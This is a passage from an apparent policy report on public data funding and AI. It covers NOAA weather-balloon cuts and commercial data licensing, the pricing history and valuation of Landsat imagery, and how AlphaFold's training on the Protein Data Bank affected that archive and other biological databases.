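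That example is weak evidence because NOAA announced most of the reductions late in March, so they could have affected only part of that month's forecasts. Mass himself warns that 2025 may have been an easier year to forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the missing balloons made forecasts 0.5 percent worse, while ordinary differences in the weather typically changed the score by 4 percent in either direction from one March to the next. The second March would still look better about 45 percent of the time.

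Meteorologists avoid this problem by forecasting the same past period twice, once with certain observations and once without them. ECMWF did this in *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), using both its physics-based system and AIFS. It withheld one whole class of data at a time, such as every measurement taken directly in the air or at the surface. Such tests can show how much a whole network improves forecasts, but not what happens when ten of 92 American sites launch fewer balloons. Leaving out all of Russia's balloons harms forecasts across the northern hemisphere, but Russia has few aircraft reports to fill the gap, while the United States has many.

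When airlines grounded much of their fleet during the pandemic, weather centres lost the readings from those planes. According to The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts*, some studies detected no effect beyond the usual variation in forecast errors, while others found that forecasts got worse in some regions. The same article reports that balloon-borne radiosondes have the second-largest effect of any type of observation on NASA's forecasting model. These findings could all be true if balloons are valuable as a group but other data can partly replace a few of them.

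Launch timing also matters, because a balloon released around midday misses the morning run of a forecasting model, though a later run can use its data. Bridge Michigan reports that most of the late launches were west of Michigan, and that the resulting gaps can grow as weather moves east because errors in a model's starting state increase over time.

The most serious claim of harm concerns 13 April 2026, when five tornadoes struck near Kansas City and injured three people. According to Dineen, that afternoon's forecast had given no chance of tornadoes. Representative Gabe Amo (2026) and 33 colleagues wrote to NOAA that no site upstream of eastern Kansas had launched a balloon beforehand, and that the service issued a tornado watch only 30 minutes before the first touchdown. The missing balloons are a plausible cause of the poor forecast, but forecasters also miss tornadoes when every balloon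 has flown. Nobody can tell whether the balloons would have made a difference here without rerunning the forecast with the missing readings, which don't exist.

Gerard calls the evidence on forecasting models mixed. He is more certain that the gaps made meteorologists less confident in their analyses, an effect the usual scores do not measure. The average effect on American forecasts was probably small, but the effect on the forecast for a particular storm may have been much larger. The case for restoring the launches did not depend on proving that forecasts had worsened on average.

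### Buying observations from companies

When the service reduced its launches in 2025, Hopkins told users it was looking for alternative sources of upper-air data. WindBorne's balloons became one of them, and NOAA's global model has used their readings since August 2025, according to *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026). NOAA also buys surface readings from private and other non-federal stations, and wind and temperature profiles from aircraft. Its 2027 budget request includes $9.75 million more for commercial satellite data.

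Both parties broadly support these data purchases. Scott Franklin, the Republican chairman of a House environment subcommittee, wants more of them, but in *Opening Statement of Chairman Scott Franklin* he describes NOAA as "the federal backbone" of forecasting. NOAA would still make the forecasts, so buying data is a much smaller change than Project 2025 proposed, but it can make the public service less open.

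A company that sells its readings to NOAA usually wants to sell them to others too, so it can license them for NOAA's internal use only, or allow NOAA to share them with other weather services but not the public. NOAA can still publish the resulting forecasts, since nobody can retrieve the readings from them. But other forecasting centres might not get the readings, and climate historians might not either unless the contract allows NOAA to archive and release them. AI developers who train directly on observations would have to buy their own copy, and their demand gives the seller another reason to restrict the licence.

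Sharing the data also helps to catch mistakes. Staff at ECMWF and Britain's Met Office compared WindBorne's measurements with their own estimates of the atmosphere, which led the company to find and correct errors in its data processing. A licence that kept the readings inside NOAA would make such checks harder.

An agency might accept the narrower licence because it costs less. Suppose a company can sell restricted licences to five government customers for $4 million a year each, earning $20 million. If NOAA wants the right to share the data with everyone, the company loses the other four sales and may ask NOAA for the full $20 million. A manager under pressure to save money will take the $4 million licence. But once the balloons have flown, extra users cost almost nothing, and restricting the data excludes everyone who can't pay.

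The five governments could solve this by buying an open licence together for $4 million each. The company would earn the same, and poorer countries and researchers would get the data free. Each government would be tempted to let the others pay, so they would need a binding agreement, perhaps through an organisation like ECMWF. American law could require the worldwide licences that WMO recommends, but Congress would then have to budget for the higher price.

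### Whether private supply saves money

The case for private supply is strongest when a company has other reasons to collect the data. Airlines fly their planes whether or not NOAA buys the temperature readings, so collecting them adds little cost. A balloon company can spread its costs among energy traders, airlines and several governments. NOAA would waste money if it built its own system to collect the same readings, and competition between sellers might improve the instruments.

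Privatising forecasting would save less than its supporters suggest. The 2027 budget request includes $603.5 million for the Weather Service's analysis, forecasting and support, which also covers upkeep of its buildings. If companies did all of this for 20 percent less, a generous assumption, taxpayers would save about $120 million a year, or roughly 35 cents per American. Most of NOAA's spending is on other things, including the satellites that companies also need. Comparing AccuWeather's costs with the Weather Service's would be misleading because AccuWeather starts with data that taxpayers have bought.

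A private supplier could also have less reason to serve people who can't pay, and warnings are most useful when everyone receives the same ones. The government could pay a company to issue them free of charge, but it would need staff able to judge the company's work. The Columbian asked Project 2025 how severe-weather warnings would work if the service lost its role as the official authority, and got no detailed answer.

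Buying observations carries a similar risk if NOAA uses them to replace its own stations. The seller could raise its price when the contract came up for renewal, or go bankrupt, and NOAA would have little to fall back on. Reopening a balloon site takes trained staff, and the Weather Service is still trying to replace those it lost in 2025.

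## Landsat images, sold and then given away

Landsat is a series of American satellites that has photographed the Earth's land surface since 1972. NASA builds and launches the satellites, and the US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, runs the archive. The government first sold the images cheaply, then let a private company sell them at a high price. It later took over sales again, and in 2008 it made the images free. Unlike ECMWF, which kept charging for delivery when it opened its data, the USGS kept no paid tier, so Landsat is a cleaner test of what happens when a price rises and then disappears.

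### The commercial years

In 1984 Congress passed the Land Remote Sensing Commercialization Act. It directed NOAA, which then ran Landsat, to transfer distribution of the images to the private sector, in the hope that sales would pay for later satellites. The company EOSAT took over and barred customers from sharing the images they bought.

Sources disagree about what EOSAT charged for a scene, an image about 185 kilometres across. The National Geospatial Advisory Committee's *Evaluation of a Range of Landsat Data Cost Sharing Models* (2019) gives $6,000, up from NOAA's $2,800, but the committee quotes $4,400 elsewhere. *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy* (Zhu, Wulder and colleagues, 2019) puts the price at up to about $4,000, and USGS also gives $4,000, so the lower figures are probably closer to what most customers paid.

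Users bought fewer images. John Schott, a professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, had graduate students who based their research on a single scene because they could not afford more. In 1990 California began mapping 40 million acres of hardwood rangeland, and images from one date cost more than $200,000. The state needed images from two seasons to tell evergreen trees from deciduous ones, but it bought only one set.

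NASA and NOAA needed a global set of images to calibrate new instruments, and EOSAT quoted them $50 million for pictures from satellites that taxpayers had bought. The advisory committee calls this a major reason why Congress repealed the law in 1992. The new Land Remote Sensing Policy Act banned restrictions on use and capped the price at the cost of filling an order. Landsat 6 then failed to reach orbit, so users felt the full effect only in 1999, when the USGS began selling Landsat 7 scenes for $600. EOSAT had to cut its prices, could no longer run the two older satellites at a profit, and gave up its rights in 2002.

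| Period | Price of a digital scene | Use |
|---|---:|---|
| 1972–1982 | $20, later $200 | About 250,000 scenes in 1976, mostly on film |
| 1983–1998 | About $3,000–4,000 | Fewer than 400 research papers a year from 1986 |
| 1999–2008 | $600 | 25,000 scenes in 2001, the best year of the period |
| Since 2009 | Free | More than 1 million scenes in 2009, about 20 times as many in 2017 |

The prices and paper counts come from Zhu and colleagues, the 1976 figure from USGS (2020), and the 2001 figure from *Opening the archive* (2012). The earliest scenes were much coarser than later ones, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others.

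Image sales never came close to paying for the satellites. The government earned $11 million from images in 2002. The committee's figures imply that Landsat 8, launched in 2013, cost about $900 million, which would have taken about 80 years to recover at that rate.

### Free images

Officials at NASA and the USGS signed the free-data policy in January 2008, and the whole archive was online by early 2009. The USGS had been sending out 53 scenes a day, and users downloaded 5,775 a day once the scenes were free.

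The USGS made other changes at about the same time as it made the images free. It switched to online delivery, where staff had previously copied each order onto a disc, and it began correcting the images' geometry. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that use grew faster than better internet connections could explain. A free download is also a weaker sign of use than a $600 purchase. The number of research papers is a stricter measure, and it rose about fourfold, to almost 1,600 in 2017, though scientific publishing as a whole also grew over that period.

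Some of the new work would have been unaffordable at the old price. One team mapped the world's surface water between 1984 and 2015 using three million scenes, which would have cost $1.8 billion at $600 each. It found that more than 180,000 square kilometres of permanent water had formed and nearly 90,000 had disappeared. Another mapped global forest loss year by year. Companies such as Descartes Labs built businesses on the images, and Google and Amazon began hosting copies.

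Making Landsat images free also brought in more of them. Ground stations in other countries had received images that the American archive lacked. From 2010 they sent these to the USGS, which reprocessed them and made them free to everyone, including the stations. The European Union then adopted a similar policy for its own satellites, although no licence obliged it or the stations to reciprocate.

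### What the images are worth

Landsat images are free, so their value can't be measured from sales, and the USGS surveyed users instead. In *Economic Valuation of Landsat Imagery*, Straub, Koontz and Loomis (2019) asked people who had downloaded scenes in 2017 whether, if Landsat were gone, they would pay a given sum between $55 and $4,400 from their existing budget for an equivalent scene. A second question raised the sum for those who said yes and lowered it for those who said no.

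The answers gave a curve P(x), the share of users who would pay at least x dollars for a scene. The average value is the area under it:

$$\bar{v} = \int_0^{3300} P(x)\,dx$$

Straub and colleagues capped their estimates at $3,300 per scene because no respondent had accepted a higher price. The average value was $183 per scene for American users and $203 for others. Multiplying these averages by 11.25 million scenes for American users and 6.86 million for others gave a total benefit of $3.45 billion for 2017. A similar survey had produced an estimate of $2.19 billion for 2011.

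The multiplication is the weak step. Heavy downloaders valued each scene less, so an average across users overstates the value of the average scene. The USGS had addresses for about 14,900 users who identified themselves as American, and $2.06 billion divided among them is about $138,000 each. Even if everyone whose country was unknown were American, the figure would be about $44,000 each, which is hard to believe for a group with so many academics.

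Straub and colleagues also left out the fifth of respondents who refused to pay even $1, treating their answers as protests against a possible fee. Some of them probably would not have paid, since Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supplied similar images free. Counting all of them as willing to pay nothing would cut the total to about $2.7 billion. But the survey also missed people who use Landsat through Google or Amazon and those who rely on maps made from it, which lowered the estimate. Only 16 percent of the main group replied.

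According to Zhu and colleagues, a separate analysis of 16 economic sectors found benefits of $1.7 billion for American users and $400 million for others in 2011. The survey for that year found $1.79 billion and $399 million. The figures are so close that the two estimates may not be independent.

*From Licensing to Open Access*, by Pidduck and colleagues, credits Zhu's paper with finding that the yearly benefit exceeded the lost income by two orders of magnitude. Zhu's paper gives no figure for lost income, but 53 scenes a day at $600 each comes to $11.6 million a year, and the yearly benefit of $2.19 billion is about 190 times that. The true loss was smaller, because the $600 was supposed to cover only the cost of filling orders, and downloads removed much of that cost.

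The case for free release doesn't depend on benefits in the billions. In Pollock's model, even on his least favourable assumptions, free access is better if the new use is worth more than about a quarter of the lost income. For Landsat, that threshold is $2.9 million a year, or 16 cents for each scene downloaded in 2017. Servers add to the cost, but the policy would fail only if users got very little value from each scene.

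### The attempt to bring fees back

In 2017 the Interior Department asked the USGS, which it oversees, to consider charging users to recover the cost of Landsat missions. The request seemed reasonable, since companies were selling services built on the images. Straub and colleagues later found that private businesses valued a scene about 60 percent more than academics and other non-federal users did. The advisory committee's Landsat group examined the options and reported in June 2019.

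| Option | The group's main objection |
|---|---|
| Charge for the whole archive | Other organisations already hold copies and could give them away |
| Charge for images from Landsat 9 onwards | Most users would switch to Sentinel-2 |
| Charge only commercial users | The government couldn't stop free users from passing images on |
| Charge for immediate access, free later | Few would pay, and most of those would be government agencies |
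| Charge for thermal images | Most of the users who need them are government agencies |

Enforcement was a particular problem because the US government can't copyright its own images. Congress would also have had to change the 1992 law, which forbade charging for the cost of the satellites. The fourth option resembles ECMWF's paid delivery, but Landsat has few customers like the power traders who pay for an early forecast.

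The group concluded that fees might raise less than they cost to collect. It gave no estimate of either amount, and all its members supported free data. Three of the ten who wrote the report worked for Google, Esri and Maxar, companies that distribute Landsat images or use them in their products. Any user could check the argument about Sentinel-2, so those interests don't weaken it.

The survey suggests that a price of $56 a scene would drive away about half of American users, and that those who stayed would mostly be long-standing users who download little. Suppose a researcher needs 1,000 scenes worth $18 each to her, and a company needs 20 worth $138 each. At $56, the company would pay $1,120, and the researcher would go without scenes worth $18,000 to her. The scene counts are invented, but the values of $18 and $138 come from the survey.

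The group was more open to selling sharper images or sharing costs with a private partner. NASA had tried a partnership in 2002 and 2003, but couldn't agree with companies on terms and risks. Germany had more success with its TerraSAR-X radar satellite. Scientists get its data free, and Airbus sells the data to companies. Landsat images have remained free since the 2019 report.

### Evidence from other public data

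Landsat's response to price was extreme, but Pollock's estimates and ECMWF's sales point the same way.

In *Does Marginal Cost Pricing of Public Sector Information Spur Firm Growth?* (2011), the economist Heli Koski compared about 14,000 architecture, engineering and technical consultancy firms in 15 countries from 2000 to 2007. Firms grew about 15 percent more a year in countries that gave away basic geographic data or charged no more than marginal cost than in countries that charged enough to recover costs. Small and medium-sized firms gained most.

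An effect that large is hard to attribute to the price of maps alone. Countries that make their data cheap may differ in other ways that help small firms, and 15 countries are too few to rule this out. The finding about firm size is easier to believe, because large firms can pay for data that small firms can't afford.

### What this means for charging AI developers

Training an AI model can take a great many satellite images, so a price per image would fall hardest on AI developers. The archive holds more than 10 million scenes, and a complete copy at $56 per scene would cost over $560 million. Google already hosts a copy, but a university group or a start-up would give up or use other data.

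A fee that only large companies pay would avoid cutting off small users. Landsat's history is weak evidence against such a fee, because the survey measured responses to a price that everyone would pay. The objection about enforcement still applies, because a large developer could get the images from someone who had them for free.

Landsat is also a poor guide to how free release affects a producer's budget. Congress had always paid for the satellites, so the USGS gave up at most $11.6 million a year. The advisory committee credits free release with strengthening congressional support, because it widened the group of people who would miss Landsat. That is the opposite of losing funding through lost political support, though nobody has tested what Congress would have done if the images had stayed on sale.

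Most users were also not building a replacement for Landsat. Someone who maps forests from Landsat images needs new images next year, so more maps mean more demand for the satellite. An AI weather model, by contrast, can take customers from the public forecast that supplied its training data. However, some companies that used Landsat did sell their own satellite images, and the government now hopes that companies like these can take over from Landsat.

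### Landsat's funding in 2026

The U.S. Government's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 includes $109 million for Landsat, to pay for "one final Government satellite" while NASA moves the programme to a commercial supplier. *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* (2026) reports that the House appropriations committee's bill would provide $110 million. For fiscal 2025, NASA had requested $150 million for the next mission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat Next on the Horizon*.

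Landsat has done better than the programmes around it. The White House wants to cut NASA's Earth science division by 52.6 percent, to $1.02 billion, according to Hill Heat's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026). The House committee offered $1.325 billion, still nearly 40 percent below the 2026 level. It also resisted the cuts proposed for the USGS, according to Villafranca's *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (2026).

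The final government satellite, Landsat 10, is due for launch in 2031, and in July NASA (2026) invited bids to build it. Under a NASA and USGS plan, the agencies will assess the commercial market in fiscal 2031, and companies will produce the data under contract from fiscal 2032. The USGS would still give the data away, provided the government buys licences that allow it.

Companies can't yet replace the Landsat satellites. A NASA review found that no combination of providers meets all of Landsat's requirements, partly because their satellites can't calibrate themselves. Many of these companies check their instruments against Landsat, so they would need a new standard if they replaced the government satellites entirely. NASA is paying one of them, EarthDaily, $4.3 million to test whether its images can meet Landsat's standards, according to Boucher (2026), in *EarthDaily wins $4.3M NASA task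 order to test its data against Landsat*.

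## The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the world's public archive of protein structures. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Protein structures don't go out of date, so a company that copies the PDB once has most of what it needs to train a model, whereas Landsat users need new images every year.

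### What the archive holds and what it costs

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. The shape largely determines what a protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Each entry in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) records the positions of the atoms in one structure. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures and passed 250,000 at the end of February 2026, according to RCSB PDB (2026), the American centre that keeps the master copy.

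Most structures come from two methods. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and calculate the shape from how the rays scatter. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze many copies of the protein in a thin film of ice and combine hundreds of thousands of images. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, put the cost at $100,000 to $300,000 per structure, for work that can take years. Many attempts fail. An American programme that ran from 2000 to 2017 deposited structures in the PDB for fewer than 3 percent of the proteins it chose.

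Scientists deposit their structures because most journals won't publish a paper on a new structure without a PDB entry, and many funders require one too. Berman and Burley describe the process in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. The researcher uploads the atomic positions and the experimental data behind them. Software checks whether the chemistry is plausible and the structure fits the data, then produces a report that the journal's reviewers can read. Staff called biocurators then correct and annotate the entry, which usually stays confidential until the paper appears, for a year at most.

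This is a strict form of reciprocity, but it applies only to the people who determine structures, probably less than 1 percent of users. The archive's CC0 licence requires nothing of other users, not even credit.

Running the archive costs much less than filling it. In 2023 the American centre budgeted $2.8 million for processing new structures, $2.2 million for preserving the archive and $2.5 million for delivering it. Berman and Burley put the cost at about $420 for each new structure and $10 a year to keep one. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy fund the centre. Partner centres in Europe, Japan and China have their own public and charitable funders. Berman and Burley list no AI company among the funders.

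### How AlphaFold learned from it

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind released in 2021, learned from known structures in the PDB and from databases of protein sequences, above all UniProt. A sequence is the order of the amino acids in the chain. Laboratories can read it cheaply from DNA, so UniProt lists more than 200 million proteins, while the PDB covers about 130,000 distinct ones. Governments pay for most of UniProt as well. (The Cali Fund, a separate scheme, asks companies to pay for using genetic sequence data.)

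A protein's sequence contains clues about its shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 touches a negatively charged one at position 80, and their attraction holds the fold together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the protein may stop working unless position 80 becomes positive. When biologists line up the protein's sequences from thousands of species, they see the two positions change together, which suggests that the positions touch.

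To predict a structure, AlphaFold searches the databases for relatives of the target protein and lines up their sequences. A neural network estimates how each pair of amino acids is placed, then converts the estimates into atomic positions. During training, the program compares these positions with the PDB's and adjusts the network to reduce the error, much as Google trained GraphCast against ERA5. The main error measure is

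$$L = \frac{1}{10}\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\;\min\left(10,\ \left\lVert T_i^{-1}x_j - \tilde{T}_i^{-1}\tilde{x}_j \right\rVert\right)$$

where x_j is the predicted position of atom j, T_i is the predicted position and orientation of amino acid i, and the tildes mark the PDB's values. Each term compares where atom j lies as seen from amino acid i in the two structures, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

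The cap of 10 ångströms keeps one large mistake from dominating the total error. If a protein has two equal halves joined by a hinge, AlphaFold might get both halves right but the hinge badly wrong. Pairs within the same half then score 0, and pairs across the hinge score 1 if they are all off by more than 10 ångströms. The total error is 0.5, and a larger mistake in the hinge would not increase it.

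DeepMind also trained AlphaFold on some of the network's own predictions. It predicted structures for about 350,000 protein sequences that had no known structure and added the high-confidence parts to the training data.

The blog post *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (couteiral, 2026) estimates that the computing for AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. The PDB held about 140,000 structures in April 2018, the cut-off for AlphaFold 2's training data. At $100,000 each, they would have cost $14 billion to determine. As with ERA5, the gap shows that the model depended on public spending, not that it drained public resources.

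### What came back

In July 2021 DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 2 and 365,000 predicted structures, including almost all human proteins, in a database hosted by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Anyone, including companies, may use the predictions if they give credit. The PDB's American website has shown about a million predicted structures beside the experimental ones since 2022.

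AlphaFold directly helped the researchers who contribute structures to the PDB. An X-ray experiment doesn't record enough information to calculate a structure from scratch, so crystallographers usually start from a similar structure that has already been solved, a technique called molecular replacement. When no similar structure is available, they can start from an AlphaFold prediction. Hill and Stein studied structures solved by molecular replacement for which researchers named a starting model. They find that by early 2024, more than half of those without a close relative in the PDB began from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10 percent of those with one.

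AlphaFold 3, published in May 2024, had more restrictive terms. It predicts how proteins bind to drugs, DNA and other molecules, which is worth more to a drug company than a protein's shape alone. DeepMind first offered it only through a website for non-commercial use, with a daily limit. After scientists protested, it released the code in November 2024 and gave academics the trained weights on request. AlphaFold 3's terms forbid commercial use and training a similar model on its predictions. The PDB imposes neither restriction on DeepMind. Google's WeatherNext terms are likewise tighter than those of the data behind its forecasts.

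Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent Alphabet set up in 2021, helped develop AlphaFold 3 and can use it commercially. In January 2024 it signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that brought in $82.5 million up front and could bring nearly $3 billion more if the projects meet all their targets. The up-front payments alone would fund the American PDB centre for about eight years. Isomorphic owes the PDB nothing for using its data.

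The open archive limits what Alphabet can gain by keeping a model closed, because rivals can train on the same structures. In November 2024, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, a model similar to AlphaFold 3, under a licence that allows commercial use.

### Whether the archive lost anything

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Structures deposited in a year | 15,436 (2020) | 20,974 (2025) |
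| Files downloaded in a year | about 535 million (2015) | 3.1 billion (2023) |
| US federal funding for five years | $34.3 million (2019–2023) | $49.4 million (2024–2028) |
| Share of deposits from companies | 5.5% (2020) | 4.6% (2024) |

The deposit figures come from *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year* (2025), published by wwPDB, the worldwide partnership that runs the archive, and from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*. The 2015 download figure comes from RCSB PDB (2016) and the 2023 figure from Berman and Burley. The funding information comes from Rutgers University's *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed*.

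Deposits to the Protein Data Bank rose 36 percent in the five years after 2020, compared with 41 percent in the five years before, so the totals show no clear effect from AlphaFold. Much of the recent growth came from improvements in electron microscopy, which accounted for 45 percent of deposits in 2025. wwPDB's *20,000 Structures Deposited to the PDB in 2025* (2025) names AI modelling tools as one of several causes.

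The PDB doesn't sell its data, so AI developers can't be taking sales from it, and they can't be adding much to its delivery costs. The whole archive was about 1.4 terabytes in 2023, so at the five cents a gigabyte used earlier for Amazon's traffic, a complete copy would cost $70 to send. Downloads have grown nearly sixfold since 2015, but nobody has published how much of the growth comes from AI companies. Drug companies often keep a private copy of the archive, which saves the PDB money and hides their use of it.

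If AlphaFold makes experiments easier, it could also raise costs by bringing in more structures to check. Even if it had caused the entire rise of about 5,500 in annual deposits between 2020 and 2025, at $420 each they would have added $2.3 million a year across all the centres. That money would have served the archive's purpose of collecting new structures.

The American centre's 2024 renewal raised its funding by 44 percent, the opposite of what a loss of political support would produce. The previous renewal, in 2019, had raised it by only about 5 percent, as Todd Bates of Rutgers reported. Inflation probably offset about half of the 2024 increase, and the rest roughly matches the growth in the centre's work. The centre processed an average of 6,424 structures a year from 2019 to 2023 and 7,651 in 2024. It had processed 7,229 in 2025 by late October, so funding may now be falling behind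 the workload. The centre has built an AI help desk to support people depositing structures, which may save staff time. A new Chinese centre, which processed nothing in 2021 and 3,108 structures in 2024, has handled about two-thirds of the worldwide growth in processing.

The grant's total includes money for later years that is less secure, because Congress funds the agencies year by year and the White House has sought deep cuts at the NSF. By September 2025, the NSF had committed $22.0 million to an award that runs until February 2029, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards.

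### Whether predictions replaced experiments

The PDB would gradually receive fewer new structures if laboratories stopped determining them experimentally because free predictions were good enough. Four studies have looked for this effect, and none found an overall fall in experiments.

Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates and Covid-19 proteins. The rate of deposits barely changed after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. More than 60 percent of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so scientists weren't just finishing old projects. Top journals kept publishing the structures at about the same rate. Hill and Stein warn that habit may explain some of this, because tenured specialists can keep doing what they were trained to do after it stops being useful.

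Hill and Stein also examined protein research other than structure determination. About 8 percent of the well-studied proteins in their sample had an experimental structure before AlphaFold, so a prediction added little for those and a great deal for the rest. They compared how quickly research on the two groups grew. For example, if papers on proteins with experimental structures rose from 100 to 110 and papers on the others rose from 10 to 13.4, the growth factors would be 1.10 and 1.34, a relative gain of 22 percent for the second group. Their estimates of this relative gain range from 16 to 25 percent. They found no such shift in early drug research.

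Mohnen and Gans reach a stronger result. For 530,495 proteins, they measured how much of each one AlphaFold predicts with confidence, then compared deposits before and after the release. Deposits of fully covered proteins rose 41 percent relative to those of proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. This is consistent with Hill and Stein's flat total, because deposits can rise in one group and fall in the other. For example, if each group had 500 deposits a year, and the well-predicted group rose to 585 while the other fell to 415, the first would have gained 41 percent on the second, but the total would still be 1,000.

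Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49 percent more structures than a baseline of other structural biologists. They matched researchers on their earlier careers, but people who adopt a new tool quickly may have been about to become more productive anyway. Google DeepMind supported the study, and its anniversary article described the result as an increase of over 40 percent in "novel" structures, although the study's figure covers all structures.

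Novelty matters because future models will train on what laboratories deposit now. Mohnen and Gans find that the extra work went into proteins that scientists had already studied, for example by showing them in a new shape or bound to a drug. The number of proteins solved for the first time did not increase, and structures with entirely new folds became less common. A laboratory that solves a protein unlike any already known helps every later model but captures little of that benefit, so it has no particular reason to choose such a protein.

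*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports nearly the opposite. Across 245,396 structures, a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, especially among proteins that it predicts with confidence. The two papers define novelty differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Mohnen and Gans track individual proteins over time, which rules out more alternative explanations than measuring a change in the whole field's trend does. But AlphaFold's confidence depends partly on how much scientists already knew about a protein's relatives, so their estimate is not free of confounding either.

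Experiments will remain necessary for some time. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10 percent of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. Yu (2026), in *The Impacts of AI at Scale*, finds that the lead authors of protein-structure papers have become more experienced on average since AI arrived, which is a more worrying sign for the archive's supply of depositors. It could mean that fewer young scientists are getting the chance to lead this work, though the average would also rise if existing leaders stayed longer.

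### Databases that lost their grants

Other biological databases have lost far more funding than the PDB, for reasons that had little to do with AI. About 4,000 laboratories use FlyBase, which collects what is known about fruit fly genes. The NIH paid around $2 million a year for it through a grant to Harvard, until the Trump administration cancelled that grant and many of the university's others in 2025.

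FlyBase had begun collecting voluntary user fees a few years earlier. The government froze these too, because Harvard had recorded them as income on the grant, according to The Transmitter's *FlyBase funding squashed amid Harvard grant terminations*. The team raised enough in donations to continue for at least a year. By March 2026 the American funding was back, but not the money for the curators in Cambridge, England, because the NIH had stopped paying foreign partners through American grants. The curators ask laboratories for $250 a year per fly researcher and warn that FlyBase will otherwise stop being updated. To replace the full $2 million, 8,000 researchers would have to pay that amount, or two from every laboratory that uses the database.

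Such crises began before AlphaFold. In 2007 the US National Library of Medicine moved millions of dollars from databases to research, leaving at least five databases short of money, according to The Scientist's *Funding Cuts Threaten Big Data*. In 2016 the NIH planned to cut the budgets of five databases on laboratory animals and yeast, including FlyBase.

The Global Biodata Coalition, which brings research funders together to support biological databases, has named the PDB as one of a set of databases essential to biology worldwide. In 2025 its director wrote in *Safeguarding Global Biodata Resources in a Challenging Funding Landscape* that many of them relied heavily on American money. Some learned that new limits on payments abroad would apply from 1 July, which left little time to adapt. The director also wrote that open databases have long struggled to track their use in ways that persuade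 funders. AI makes this worse, because a trained model can answer a scientist's question without a visit to the database. Databases could plausibly lose support this way, but no such losses have been measured so far.

Companies know that they depend on these resources. When panellists at a 2026 industry conference were asked which public databases they relied on, they quickly named the PDB and about a dozen others (Clinical Research News, *The Invisible Infrastructure*, 2026).

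### Replacing a grant with subscriptions

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), a database of research on the genes of thale cress, replaced its public grant with subscriptions. Plant biologists study this small weed much as medical researchers study mice. The NSF phased out TAIR's grant, which ended in 2013, and the staff formed a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began selling subscriptions to universities, companies and individuals. People without a subscription can view a limited number of pages each month, and TAIR releases new data to everyone after a year. Reiser and colleagues, who worked on the database, reported in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (2016) that it was supporting itself a year after the switch.

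TAIR, like ECMWF, charges for timely access to data, and the cost falls on plant biologists who look up genes every week. A developer that wants one large copy for training could wait for the free release. This funding model also depends on having many institutions that need the database, and reports on its success come from people who run it.

TAIR's approach would be harder for the PDB to adopt, because anyone may republish the structures it has already released and nearly 500 other databases reuse its data. Journals would also be forcing scientists to deposit their results in an archive that some of their colleagues couldn't afford to use. Swiss-Prot, now the expert-checked part of UniProt, set a precedent for charging only companies when it introduced a fee for commercial users in the late 1990s, after its own funding crisis. It dropped the fee after the NIH agreed to support UniProt,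 which suggests that its managers preferred public funding.

### The structures that companies keep

Drug companies hold thousands of unpublished protein structures, many showing the protein bound to a possible drug. The PDB has too few structures of this kind. In March 2025 a group including AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson announced that they would use their private structures to improve OpenFold3, an open model similar to AlphaFold 3. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined later that year.

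The companies use federated learning, which lets them train a shared model without showing each other their data. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and sends back only the adjusted parameters. In the simplest version, a coordinator averages them, weighted by the number of structures n each company used:

$$\theta = \frac{n_1\theta_1 + n_2\theta_2 + \dots}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots}$$

The coordinator averages the companies' parameter values, weighted by how many structures each company has, without ever receiving the structures. If a company with 3,000 structures returns 0.50 for one parameter and a company with 1,000 returns 0.70, the shared model gets 0.55.

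This project doesn't have to deposit anything in the PDB. The structures stay with their owners, and only members can use the improved model, although it builds on an open model trained on the PDB. This arrangement fits the definition of a commons better than the PDB does, because members set the rules and only contributors may use the result. It also excludes everyone who doesn't contribute, including universities, which solves the free-rider problem that the PDB leaves unsolved.

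Companies still deposit some structures in the ordinary way, 745 in 2021 and 899 in 2024. Their share of the total has stayed around 5 or 6 percent in most recent years, so pooling hasn't visibly replaced public deposits, though the project is too new for much of an effect to show. At $420 each, the PDB could take in 5,000 private structures for $2.1 million, so cost isn't the obstacle to sharing more. The difficulty is that competitors can learn what a company is working on from a structure showing a compound bound to its target. That matters less once a project has ended, so companies could deposit structures from abandoned projects with little commercial harm. The journals' rule won't make them do it, because it applies only to structures that scientists publish.

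## Wikipedia, libraries and the cost of AI crawlers

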